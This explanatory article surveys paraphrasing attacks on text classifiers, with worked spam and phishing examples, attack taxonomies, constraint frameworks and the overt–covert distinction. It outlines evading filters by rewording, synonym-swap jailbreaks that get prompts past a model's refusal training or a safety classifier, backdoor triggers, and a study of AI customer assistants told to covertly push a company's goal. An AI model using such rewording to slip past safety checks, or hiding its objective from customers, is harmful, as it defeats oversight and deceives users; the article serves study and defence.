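# Paraphrasing Attacks on Text Classifiers: Classification, Overt and Covert Forms, and Defences

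## What a paraphrasing attack is

A paraphrasing attack rewords a text so that a classifier (software that sorts texts into categories) puts it in the wrong category, while people still take the same message from it. Likely targets include spam filters, fake-news detectors, programs that judge whether a review is favourable, and detectors of AI-written text. The subject belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them.

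### Scores and thresholds

A text classifier is a model that assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. It computes a score for each label, usually a probability, and a rule turns the scores into a decision. The simplest rule picks the label with the highest probability. Spam filters instead block a message only if its probability of being spam is above a threshold, because blocking a job offer may do more harm than letting an advertisement through.

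In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) assigned a value of 1 to a correct decision and −1 to a missed spam email. A blocked legitimate email had a value of −10 in one version of their test, −100 in another and −1000 in a third. At −10, a filter that maximises expected value blocks a message when the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1, a probability of about 85%. At −1000, the probability has to exceed 99.8%.

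The classic spam filter is naive Bayes, which treats every word as a separate piece of evidence. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, write its score as a sum:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{spam})}{P(\text{legit})}+\sum_{i}\log\frac{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{spam})}{P(\text{word}_i\mid\text{legit})}$$

The first term reflects how common spam is in all mail. Each later term is the weight of one word, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The filter learns these weights by counting words in messages that people have labelled. Most recent research attacks neural networks, which have no fixed weight for each word but also produce a score and a decision.

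### A spam email, reworded

Suppose that half of all incoming mail is spam, so the first term is zero, and that the threshold is the one for the mildest penalty, 5.5 to 1, or 1.7 on the logarithmic scale. A spammer sends "Cheap watches, free shipping, buy now" and the filter blocks it. The spammer then tries "Affordable watches, delivery included, order today". The two messages compare as follows, with weights invented for illustration.

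| Original word | Weight | New word | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 1.5 | affordable | 0.3 |
| watches | 0.8 | watches | 0.8 |
| free | 1.4 | included | −0.2 |
| shipping | 0.1 | delivery | 0.1 |
| buy | 0.8 | order | 0.4 |
| now | 0.2 | today | 0.1 |
| **Score** | **4.8** | **Score** | **1.5** |

A score of 4.8 corresponds to a spam probability of 99%, and 1.5 to one of 82%. The second message is still more likely spam than not, but its score is below the threshold, so it reaches the inbox, where the recipient reads the same offer. Replacing only "cheap", "free" and "buy" would have been enough, since that lowers the score to 1.6.

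The filter's new decision is an error, because wording is only a clue to whether an email is spam, and changing it does not make the email legitimate. *An evaluation of Naive Bayesian anti-spam filtering* points out that a message is spam because it is mailed blindly to masses of people.

Dalvi and colleagues ran an experiment very close to this one. Their simulated spammer could replace up to 20 words in each email with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database of English. Of 481 spam emails, a naive Bayes filter with the mildest penalty missed 94 before the replacements and 408 after them. The procedure didn't check that a synonym fitted its sentence, so some of the altered emails may have read badly, but it already used the principle of the paraphrasing attack.

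### Why text differs from images

The reworded email is an adversarial example, an input deliberately designed to make a model err. The term comes from work on images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took pictures that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. For a picture $x$, a classifier $f$ and a wrong label $l$, this is the smallest $r$ such that $f(x+r)=l$. For AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, the average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where each pixel runs from 0 to 1. People could hardly tell the altered pictures from the originals, yet the network labelled all the altered pictures shown in the paper "ostrich". Random noise does much less damage. A classifier was still right about half the time on handwritten digits that noise had made hardly readable,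 but it was never right after far fainter changes computed to fool it.

An attacker can make a pixel a thousandth brighter but cannot change a word by such a small amount, because words are discrete. As the language-model researcher Stephen Merity put it in TechTalks' *If AI can read, then plain text can be weaponized*, "You can't say I want 10 percent more of the word 'dog'". *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018) notes that there is no obvious way to measure the distance between two texts and, separately, that an attacker has no gradient over words to follow. (A gradient shows how a model's output would respond to a tiny change in each input number.) Models do convert words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in which words of similar use lie close together. But swapping words for their neighbours in that space without regard to syntax produces sentences that look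 odd to a reader, as Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues explain in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018). *Evasion Attacks* (2026) adds that results in language depend heavily on tokenization, the way a model cuts text into pieces before processing it.

Text also differs from images in that readers can see any change to it if they compare the two versions. As Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) observe in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, two different texts are never entirely indistinguishable. An invisible change to an image cannot change its correct label, since a panda that looks exactly as before is still a panda. Text offers no such guarantee, and even a small edit can change the meaning. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) compare a sentence saying that Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880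 with one saying that Tadakatsu moved there in 1881, which uses nearly the same words but states a different fact. They consider paraphrase the direct analogue in language of image noise, but they found precise paraphrases too hard to generate and inserted distracting sentences instead.

The recipient of a reworded spam email has no original to compare it with. An attack is overt if such a reader would notice something wrong with the text, and covert otherwise.

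### From spam to "paraphrasing attacks"

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the first work in the field to 2004 and calls it a misconception to begin with the later results on images, as accounts often do. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed closely by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get spam past simple filters and leave it readable. Spammers of the time misspelled telltale words and padded their messages with innocent ones. In 2013 two groups independently developed attacks that follow a model's gradient. Biggio and colleagues wanted to evade security software such as malware detectors, while Szegedy and colleagues were trying to understand what neural networks had learned, and had expected that only substantial changes to a picture would alter its label.

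Researchers then asked the same question about language. Alzantot and colleagues replaced words with synonyms, and other groups, listed by Morris and colleagues, generated whole paraphrases with machine translation. These attacks preceded *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (2019), in which Lei, Wu and colleagues from the University of Texas at Austin, IBM Research and Amazon combined sentence rewording with single-word replacement. They used an efficient search to choose among the many possible combinations.

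In one of the paper's examples, the attack changed a single sentence in a review of a dog groomer, replacing "the pricing" with "the price" and "big name conglomerates out there" with "big names below". The classifier's rating went from 100% positive to 100% negative. In another, the classifier labelled a fake news story fake with 100% confidence before the attack and real with 77% confidence after it. The paper's spam example works in the opposite direction from the watches example, with a message from a programming mailing list going from certainly legitimate to certainly spam. An attacker could use this to keep someone else's mail from arriving.

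Lei and colleagues called their method a "joint sentence and word paraphrasing attack". The shorter name "paraphrasing attack" spread through press coverage. VentureBeat and TechTalks both presented the 2019 research as a study of "paraphrasing" attacks, and The Daily Swig's *Adversarial attacks against machine learning systems* later reported that text-based attacks had been "dubbed" paraphrasing attacks. The term now appears in research titles such as *Paraphrasing Attack Resilience of Various AI-Generated Text Detection Methods* (2026). *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) gives paraphrasing as its example of an evasion attack, which changes the input to an already trained model. Language models have made rewording easy, and *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) reports lower detection by real email filters after such models rephrased the messages.

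Lingfei Wu of IBM Research, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, told TechTalks that paraphrasing is "the right way to define adversarial" for models that work on text. There is a good case for this. If every change to a text is visible, the size of the change cannot serve as the definition, and sameness of meaning is the natural replacement. A reworded sentence can then qualify even if it shares few words with the original, but changing 1880 to 1881 does not qualify because it alters the meaning. Biggio and Roli had already argued that attackers in general have no reason to keep changes as small as possible and will make whatever permitted change misleads the model most. The weakness of Wu's definition is that meaning cannot be measured exactly. Even in the dog groomer review, "big names below" is a doubtful equivalent of the original phrase, since "out there" refers to the market at large and "below"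 does not.

### What the attacker knows and wants

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, which according to Biggio and Roli includes the training data, the features the model uses, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. Lei and colleagues' search is white-box because it uses the classifier's gradient. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs. Alzantot and colleagues' attack was black-box, with access to predicted labels and confidence scores. It changed five words in a film review, including "terrible" to "horrific" and "kids" to "youngsters". The classifier's answer went from negative with 78.0% confidence to positive with 59.8%, although the review was still clearly negative.

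Intermediate cases are called gray-box attacks. Biggio and Roli note that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone who attacks a spam filter, for example, knows what the filter is for and roughly what kind of data it was trained on.

Dalvi and colleagues gave their simulated spammer complete knowledge of the filter. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic and studied attackers who must learn about the classifier themselves. Their work on good words, which spammers add to a message without rewording it, suggests how much access to the filter helps. A spammer with no feedback could get half of the blocked spam through by adding 150 words or fewer, while one who could send test messages to the filter needed only 30. Pin-Yu Chen, another author of the 2019 paper, told The Daily Swig that black-box tests are the more practical way to judge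 a deployed system, while white-box tests help developers find a model's limits.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it assigns the one the attacker chose in advance. The distinction disappears when there are only two labels, but it matters for a filter like SpamBayes, which has three. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) describes how SpamBayes compares a message's score with two thresholds and labels it spam, legitimate or unsure. A spammer who will settle for "unsure" has an easier task than one who needs "legitimate". In the older security literature, "targeted" often means aimed at particular users or samples, so Biggio and Roli call targeted attacks error-specific and untargeted attacks error-generic.

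### What a paraphrase must keep

A paraphrase must above all keep the message, or the attack will not serve its purpose. Dalvi and colleagues remark that a spammer will not alter an email so far that it no longer helps to sell the product. Other requirements depend on the situation. Someone disguising a plagiarised essay, for example, needs correct grammar. Morris and colleagues describe an attack as a search for a changed text that achieves the attacker's goal within a set of constraints, which may concern meaning, grammar, the number of characters changed, and whether the result looks unmodified. Paraphrasing in general does not limit the number of characters changed, since a good rewording may replace nearly all of them.

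A paraphrase normally has the same correct label as the original text, so a change in the classifier's answer counts as a mistake. Morris and colleagues give an exception, a classifier that sorts passages into Modern English and Early Modern English, the language of Shakespeare. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" preserves a passage's meaning but may change its correct label, in which case a change in the classifier's answer is not a mistake.

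Detectors of AI-written text raise a similar difficulty, because their labels concern who wrote a text, not what it says. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) used software to paraphrase 100 human and 100 machine documents and scored the results with Fast-DetectGPT, one such detector. The gap between the two groups' average scores shrank from 4.80 to 1.18, since a paraphrase carries the marks of the paraphraser. A machine-written essay is still machine-written after a program rewords it, so the label "human" is wrong. But if a program rewords a person's essay sentence by sentence, the correct label is no longer obvious, even if the meaning survives.

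## Where paraphrasing sits among attacks on machine learning

### Three axes

*Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classifies attacks on learning systems along three axes. The first and broadest division is between causative attacks, which tamper with the data from which the model learns, and exploratory attacks, which leave the training alone and act on the finished model. The second axis is the kind of harm. An integrity attack gets harmful input past the classifier, while an availability attack causes so many errors that the system becomes unusable. The third axis, specificity, runs from targeted attacks, which concern one input or a few, to indiscriminate attacks, for which any error of the right kind will do.

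Two options on each of three axes give eight classes. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) illustrates them with a spam filter that works from the words in a message. In the causative integrity example, a spammer who plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" first sends a harmless message containing the same words, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?" A filter that has learned to accept the harmless message will probably accept the advertisement too. A paraphrase does the reverse, since it keeps the meaning and changes the words. In the causative availability example, the attacker sends spam padded with ordinary words, and a filter that trains on it starts to block ordinary mail. In the exploratory integrity example, a spammer disguises a message without influencing the filter's training. In the exploratory availability example,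 an attacker floods someone's inbox.

A paraphrasing attack is exploratory. Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, make the distinction precise by describing attack and defence as a game. The defender chooses a learning procedure $H$. The attacker chooses one procedure for altering the training data, $A^{(\text{train})}$, and another for altering the data on which the finished model is judged, $A^{(\text{eval})}$. The learning procedure then produces a classifier $f$ from the training data, and the last step compares its answer $f(x)$ with the correct label $y$ for each item. In an exploratory attack, $A^{(\text{train})}$ plays no part. In a paraphrasing attack, $A^{(\text{eval})}$ rewords the text and leaves its correct label as it was, and the attacker wins if

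$$f(x')\neq y,\qquad\text{where } x'=A^{(\text{eval})}(x).$$

The spammer who reworded the watches email was trying to get unwanted mail past the filter, which is an integrity violation. According to Huang and colleagues, the known attacks by real spammers tend to be exploratory integrity attacks like this one.

Other paraphrasing attacks fit the second axis less well. When Lei and colleagues reworded a legitimate mailing-list message until the classifier labelled it spam, they caused a false alarm. This can be classed as an availability attack under the 2010 version of the scheme, even if the attacker blocks only one message, but the 2006 and 2011 definitions require enough errors to make the system unusable. In practice, an attacker who wanted to block someone else's mail this way would also have to change the message before the filter read it. A film review has no natural place on this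 axis, because Barreno and colleagues built their analysis for security software that separates harmful items from benign ones, and neither a favourable nor an unfavourable review is harmful input.

On the third axis, a spammer who must deliver one particular advertisement is near the targeted end, and one who can choose among many is near the indiscriminate end. This sense of "targeted" does not depend on whether the attacker has picked a particular wrong label in advance.

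### The NIST taxonomy

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy that is meant to give the field a common vocabulary. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, begin with the type of system. Predictive AI assigns labels or estimates numbers, and generative AI produces content such as text and images. They divide attacks on predictive systems into three main classes:

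- Poisoning attacks interfere with training.
- Evasion attacks alter the inputs to a model that is already in use.
- Privacy attacks extract information about the training data or about the model itself.

These classes largely match the older terms. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* defines poisoning as a causative attack that injects specially crafted items into the training data. Evasion covers the exploratory attacks that make a classifier err. Huang and colleagues already added privacy to the Berkeley scheme in 2011.

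A paraphrasing attack on a text classifier is therefore an evasion attack. Vassilev and colleagues list evasion under integrity violations, which they define as forcing a system to "misperform against its intended objectives". That definition covers the film review, the blocked mailing-list message and the watches email, so the NIST scheme suits paraphrasing better than the Berkeley one. Vassilev and colleagues also divide black-box evasion attacks by what the model returns to the attacker. Score-based attacks use the model's confidence scores, as Alzantot and colleagues' synonym attack did, while decision-based attacks use only the final label.

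An evasion attack does not have to involve any computation. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers had made by simple means such as cropping, masking and blurring images. By the same standard, a spammer who rewords an advertisement by hand has carried out an evasion attack.

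Some attacks that preserve meaning count as poisoning rather than evasion, because they corrupt the training data. In a backdoor attack, the attacker alters that data so that the model later gives a chosen answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Vassilev and colleagues cite work by Chen and others that built such triggers from meaning-preserving changes to characters, words and sentences.

The body of the NIST report mentions paraphrasing only once, as a defence. A system can paraphrase a user's prompt before a generative model processes it, to try to disrupt an attack that depends on exact wording. The glossary has no entry for paraphrasing, and the passage on evasion in text says only that altered texts must respect the meaning of the original. Specific ways of changing a text are too detailed for NIST's scheme, which classifies attacks by goal, capability and knowledge and is deliberately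 independent of the type of data.

Synonym swapping does appear in the generative half of the taxonomy, as a technique for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to produce output that its developer has tried to prevent. The taxonomy's example is writing "pilfer" for "steal". Vassilev and colleagues explain that such a prompt can fall outside the range of examples used to train the model to refuse, even though the model can still interpret it. The spammer uses the same technique, but to get a wrong label rather than prohibited output.

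Paraphrasing attacks and jailbreaks can overlap. Developers often place a classifier in front of a generative model to flag harmful prompts, and rewording a prompt to get it past that classifier is a paraphrasing attack in the strict sense. If the model then answers the prompt, the rewording has also worked as a jailbreak. A generative model can itself be the text classifier, as when someone asks it to judge whether reviews are favourable.

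### Characters, words and sentences

Surveys of attacks on text make the finer distinctions that NIST leaves out. They usually sort attacks by the unit of text that the attacker changes. Huq and Pervin (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defense on Texts*, use four levels, namely character, word, sentence and multi-level, the last being any combination of the other three. Some authors also speak of phrases. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), for example, describes an attack by Liang and colleagues as working on words and phrases. Applied to the email "Cheap watches, free shipping, buy now", the levels look like this:

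| Unit changed | Altered message |
|---|---|
| Character | Che4p watches, fr ee shipping, buy now |
| Word | Affordable watches, complimentary shipping, order now |
| Phrase | Cheap watches, delivery included, buy now |
| Sentence | Order a watch today and pay little for it and nothing for delivery |
| Several at once | Affordable watches, delivery included, b.uy now |

Character changes can be very simple. Huq and Pervin describe an attack by Hosseini and colleagues on Perspective, a tool from Google and Jigsaw that scores comments for toxicity. Putting a dot or a space inside a toxic word, or swapping two of its letters, lowered the score. *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (2023) repeats the usual objection that a spell checker easily catches such attacks. A spell checker does not help against the word and phrase versions in the table,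 which contain no misspellings.

The surveys agree fairly well on what a character-level attack is, but not on what a sentence-level attack is. Huq and Pervin say that a sentence-level attack generally inserts new sentences and that no other approach has been explored. This was already wrong when they wrote it, because in 2018 Iyyer and colleagues had published a network that rewrites a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical structure, and had used it to attack classifiers. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) defines the sentence level as inserting, replacing or deleting sentences. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* (2024) describes it as inserting, removing and paraphrasing sentences or parts of them. The 2023 survey of language-model vulnerabilities uses "sentence-level" to mean manipulating groups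 of words within a sentence.

*Adversarial Machine Learning in Text Analysis and Generation* (2021) states that sentence-level attacks are usually based on paraphrasing. But its examples include the work of Jia and Liang, who inserted distracting sentences instead of paraphrasing.

A second disagreement is about whether replacing words with synonyms counts as paraphrasing. The 2021 survey just mentioned puts synonyms at the word level and associates paraphrasing with sentences. Morris and colleagues describe synonym substitution as an easier way to generate "a subset of paraphrases", and the 2019 survey of images, graphs and text uses the phrase "sentence and word paraphrasing" for the attack by Lei and colleagues. The broader usage makes more sense, because "Affordable watches, complimentary shipping, order now" says the same thing as the original in other words, which is what people ordinarily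 mean by a paraphrase, even though the word order is the same.

Surveys classify attacks that mix levels inconsistently. Lei and colleagues changed both sentences and single words, which makes their attack multi-level by Huq and Pervin's definition, but the survey of social network applications lists it under sentence-level attacks. Huq and Pervin discuss the TextBugger attack under the character level, although one of its five kinds of edit replaces a word with another of similar meaning.

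A paraphrasing attack rewords a text and keeps its meaning, so both synonym swaps and rewritten sentences qualify. An inserted sentence does not, because it adds a statement and leaves the original wording in place. Nor does a typo, because the intended word is the same. A claim about "sentence-level attacks" may therefore have much less to do with paraphrase than a claim about "word-level attacks". Most of the research concerns smaller changes, and according to *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021), the predominant type of attack modifies tokens, such as single words.

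### The four parts of an attack

How an attack works depends on more than the unit of text it changes. *TextAttack* (2020), which introduced a software library of the same name, divides an attack on a text-processing model into four parts. A goal function determines whether the attack has succeeded, for example by checking whether the classifier's label is now wrong. A transformation produces possible changes to a text. Constraints determine which changed texts are acceptable versions of the original, and a search method queries the model and selects the most promising ones.

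Morris and colleagues express the goal and the constraints as functions that are either true or false. Given a model $F$ and an original text $x$ that it classifies correctly, an attacker looks for an altered text $x_{\text{adv}}$ such that

$$G(F,x_{\text{adv}})=\text{true}\quad\text{and}\quad C_i(x,x_{\text{adv}})=\text{true}\ \text{ for } i=1,\dots,n.$$

Here $G$ is the goal function and $C_1,\dots,C_n$ are the constraints. The transformation and the search method are absent from the condition. They affect whether the attacker finds a suitable text, and how quickly, but they have no bearing on what counts as success. Typical choices for three kinds of attack are as follows:

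| Part | Typo attack | Synonym attack | Full paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal function | Any wrong label | Any wrong label | Any wrong label |
| Transformation | Insert, delete, swap or replace characters | Replace a word with a near neighbour in an embedding space | Rewrite the whole sentence with a second model |
| Search method | Find the words that most affect the score, then misspell those | Try replacements and build on the versions that most reduce the score of the correct label | Generate many rewrites and submit them one by one |
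| Constraints | A limit on the number of characters changed | Replacements must be close in meaning and fit the context | Same meaning, correct grammar and natural style, with no limit on characters changed |

The typo column resembles DeepWordBug, an attack by Gao and colleagues that first estimates how much each word contributes to the classification. The synonym column describes attacks like that of Alzantot and colleagues, who used a language model to discard replacements that did not fit the surrounding words. Iyyer and colleagues' network is one way to perform the transformation in the last column.

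Full paraphrasing differs from the other two attacks in how it enforces constraints. In those attacks, a program can count changed characters, or reject a synonym that is too far from the original word, at every step of the search. An attack that generates whole paraphrases relies much more on the generator to meet the constraints. Morris and colleagues write that such systems follow the constraints on grammar and naturalness "implicitly", because their designers want perfect paraphrases. If the generator writes badly or changes the meaning, there may be no later check to catch the mistake.

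Separating the parts of an attack lets researchers change one and keep the rest. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) describes a set of word-replacement attacks built with the TextAttack library, all meant to produce any wrong label. None of them could change the same word twice or replace stopwords, which are very common words such as "the". The search method varied, and several attacks used beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best altered texts at each step and extends only those. A low-budget version kept two texts and considered up to 5 candidates, and a high-budget version kept ten and considered up to 50. Two other beam-search attacks had the same budget as each other, between these two levels, but one took its replacement words from a language model and the other from an embedding space. If one of that pair does better, the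 source of the words is the likely reason.

Comparing attacks' success rates without accounting for their constraints can be misleading. Jin and colleagues reported a higher success rate for TextFooler, their synonym attack, than Alzantot and colleagues had reported for theirs, which suggested that TextFooler had the better search method. When Morris and colleagues applied the same constraints to both, Alzantot and colleagues' search method did better. TextFooler's apparent advantage was due to looser constraints, which let more altered texts count as successes.

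### Four constraints on the altered text

Morris and colleagues sort constraints into four categories, building on Gilmer and colleagues' earlier classification of what attackers are free to do. They illustrate each category with an altered version of Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" that violates the constraint.

Semantics constraints require the altered text to keep the original meaning, so changing "summer's" to "winter's" violates them. Grammaticality constraints concern grammatical errors, such as "Shall I compares thee", which is still understandable.

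Overlap constraints limit how much the two texts may differ character by character. A common measure is edit distance, the number of single characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other. Changing "free" to "fr3e" gives an edit distance of 1, while changing "buy" to "order" gives 5, even though only the second change looks normal. In the Shakespeare example, the version that breaks the constraint is full of extra letters, digits and symbols, with "summer's" written as "5umm3r's".

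Non-suspicion requires the altered text to look unmodified. "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" keeps the meaning of Shakespeare's line and, in Morris and colleagues' judgement, its grammar. But "gonna" is first recorded in 1806, long after Shakespeare's death, and clashes with "thee", so a reader may suspect that someone has changed the line. Suspicion also depends on where the text appears, since a sentence that would pass in a young child's homework might stand out in an academic paper.

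Morris and colleagues then set out in a table which constraints each type of attack is meant to meet. Synonym substitution and the insertion or removal of words are meant to meet all four. Character substitution is meant to meet all except grammaticality, since its designers accept misspellings. They expect readers to correct the misspellings and, if there are only a few, not to find them suspicious. General paraphrase is meant to meet the constraints on semantics, grammaticality and non-suspicion, but not the one on edit distance.

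To defend against attacks, some researchers have trained models to withstand every change within a certain edit distance. This guarantee covers typos well, but a paraphrase can exceed the limit.

The ticks are easier to misread because they record what an attack's designers intend, not what the attack achieves. A paraphrase preserves meaning by definition, but a program designed to paraphrase may produce text that does not. *Reversible Jump Attack to Textual Classifiers with Modification Reduction* notes that text from sentence-level attacks is hard to keep imperceptible. This does not contradict the tick for non-suspicion, which records only an aim. The same caution applies to synonyms, which have a tick in every column. In one of Morris and colleagues' examples, TextFooler changed the review "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction".

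## What separates an overt attack from a covert one

An attack on a text classifier is overt if someone reading the altered text without the original would suspect that it had been manipulated. It is covert if the reader would accept the wording as ordinary, even if they distrust the message for other reasons. For example, a scammer might alter an email that begs for money in broken English. The recipient may distrust it as much as they would have distrusted the original, but the attack is covert if they don't notice the alteration.

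A reader can also notice a mistake without suspecting manipulation. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) give two altered versions of a sentence from a film review in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*. One misspells "graced" as "gaced", which a reader may put down to careless typing. The other replaces "american teen comedies" with "usa childish comedies", which looks much more like the work of a program. Tonni and colleagues conclude that suspicion comes in degrees, so "overt" and "covert" are best understood as the two ends of a scale.

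### Established terms that match

"Overt" and "covert" are informal terms here, since the usual taxonomies of attacks on text do not sort paraphrasing attacks this way, but they correspond to established terms. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) distinguishes perceivable attacks, such as a conspicuous patch on a picture, from non-perceivable ones, such as noise too faint to see. Taken literally, this distinction would make almost every attack on text perceivable, because words are visible. The non-suspicion constraint from Morris and colleagues is a closer match. It requires a changed text to look unmodified to someone who has not seen the original. An attack is covert if the text it produces meets this constraint and overt if it does not.

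The word "imperceptible" has two meanings in this field. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) separates visual imperceptibility, where the altered text looks the same, from semantic imperceptibility, where it means the same. A fluent paraphrase is semantically imperceptible even if it shares almost no words with the original, though anyone who compared the two texts would see the difference immediately.

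*When Data Manipulation Meets Attack Goals* (2025), a survey of attacks on models that process images and text together, prefers the term "stealthiness", meaning concealment from both human observers and defence mechanisms. The survey explains that attackers who cannot avoid visible traces try to make them look natural rather than make them smaller. Naturalness is harder to measure objectively than size, and anyone who paraphrases a text faces this problem.

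Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) formally defined "overt" and "covert" for audio attacks in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, a study of systems that identify people by their voices. They graded attacks by whether they get past human listeners and automatic checks on the signal. An overt attack does not try to get past the listeners. A covert attack is one that the automatic checks can detect but listeners cannot, and a surreptitious attack leaves no conclusive evidence for either.

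These definitions don't cover an attack that tries to deceive listeners and fails. Travers and colleagues tested one such attack, Devil's Whisper, which hides a spoken command in a song. Lightly trained listeners rated its recordings abnormal 93.7% of the time, and rated recordings with a crude, undisguised added tone abnormal 94.4% of the time. Travers and colleagues classed both attacks as overt, so in practice they judged attacks by result, not intention. The same rule makes sense for text, since readers see only the result.

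### Other meanings of "covert"

*Semantic Stealth* (Roa, Mahbub and colleagues, 2024) uses "covert" for text added to a film review to make a classifier misjudge whether the review is favourable. A language model generates candidate pieces of text, and at each step the attack adds the one that most increases the classifier's error. The simplest version produced repetitive strings such as "perfect perfect perfect perfect". A later version instructs the language model to paraphrase the review so that the addition blends in. Although this version is covert and uses paraphrase, it is an insertion rather than a paraphrasing attack because the original review stays in place.

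*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "overt" and "covert" to describe instructions given to AI assistants that companies deploy to advise customers, not changes made to an existing text. In the overt condition, the company's instructions gave the assistant an objective, such as getting an airline customer to take a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. In the covert condition, the instructions also required the assistant to hide the objective and write like a neutral adviser.

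Concealment still made detection harder. When the assistant had to hide its objective, detectors trained only on overt examples scored 53% (chance is 50%) at telling whether a sales push came from the company's instructions. Training on several styles of instruction raised the score to 84%.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) uses "covertness" similarly, for the degree to which people are unaware of how an AI system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences. In industrial control, "covert attack" has a different technical meaning. *A Variational Autoencoder Framework for Robust, Physics-Informed Cyberattack Recognition* (2023) describes an attacker who changes the commands to a machine and also manipulates its sensor readings, so that anyone relying on the readings misses the change. This is almost the reverse of how Travers and colleagues use the term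 in their work on sound, where automatic checks can expose a covert attack.

### Five action spaces and one phishing email

Whether an attack needs to be covert depends partly on what the attacker is free to do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes five action spaces, or sets of inputs from which an attacker may choose. Suppose a phisher wants a filter to pass the email "Your account is locked. Sign in here to unlock it", which links to a fake bank page. The five spaces would allow the following versions.

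| Action space | What the attacker may do | Possible version |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given email in ways that no person can detect | The same words on screen, with some letters replaced by identical-looking ones from another alphabet |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given email in any way that keeps its content | "Y0ur acc0unt is l0cked. S1gn in here to unl0ck it" |
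| Non-suspicious input | Write any email that looks real | "Your March statement is ready" |
| Content-constrained input | Write any email that delivers the request and the link | "acct problem!!! sign in >>> here" |
| Unconstrained input | Submit anything at all | "violin Tuesday Tuesday gravel" |

An attacker who makes an indistinguishable or content-preserving change starts from a text that someone else supplied. In the other three cases, the attacker writes the text from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues note that Barreno and colleagues had already drawn this distinction for spam.

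A paraphrasing attack is content-preserving if the attacker has to deliver a particular message. For example, a phisher might write "We have had to lock your account. Please sign in below to restore access." This change is much less conspicuous than replacing letters with digits, but both belong to the same action space because content preservation does not limit how visible a change may be. If the phisher can choose a different pretext, the attack is content-constrained, and it may also be overt or covert.

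The phishing email must be both non-suspicious and content-constrained, which Gilmer and colleagues list as separate situations. An email that looks genuine but has no link is useless to the phisher, and one that has the link but looks fake will deceive few people. Morris and colleagues' scheme handles this case better because an attack can combine its constraints on meaning and non-suspicion.

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to make indistinguishable changes, and found no compelling example. They accept that an attacker may be able to deny a subtle attack or use it for longer before anyone detects it. But attackers who cannot make an invisible change can make a visible one or start from something else. They illustrate this with research on stop signs altered to mislead self-driving cars. Knocking the sign over is easier and requires no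 knowledge of machine learning. A phisher has even less reason to keep a change invisible, because nobody else has seen the original email and the phisher can write another.

### The same text before three observers

An attack that one observer notices may escape another. Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024), in *SoK*, built the observer into the definition. They were working on images, but the idea applies equally to text. They represent an observer as a function $D$ that gives 1 for an input it judges to be adversarial and 0 for one it judges to be ordinary. If $A$ is the set of adversarial inputs and $B$ the set of ordinary ones, the quantity of interest is

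$$\zeta=\left|\Pr_{x\leftarrow A}[D(x)=1]-\Pr_{x\leftarrow B}[D(x)=1]\right|.$$

This is the difference between how often an observer flags adversarial inputs and how often it flags ordinary ones. A difference of zero means the observer's verdicts do not separate the two groups.

The second term matters because people are suspicious of ordinary material too. Listeners rated Devil's Whisper abnormal in 93.7% of cases, but they gave the same rating to randomly chosen genuine recordings in 30.0% of cases, so $\zeta$ is about 0.64. For noisy genuine recordings, the figure was 46.2%, which reduces $\zeta$ to about 0.47. An awkwardly reworded email would likewise stand out less among hastily written messages than among a bank's official notices.

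Three observers matter for text:

- **A reader with the original** can compare the two versions line by line. A teacher who has found the source of a plagiarised essay is in this position, but the recipient of a phishing email is not.
- **A reader without the original** has to judge the text on its own. The definitions of "overt" and "covert" at the start of this section refer to this reader.
- **A detection program** looks for signs of tampering. It is separate from the classifier that the attacker is trying to mislead.

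People also differ in how readily they detect changes. Gilmer and colleagues point out that detection depends on how much time observers have and whether they are motivated to look.

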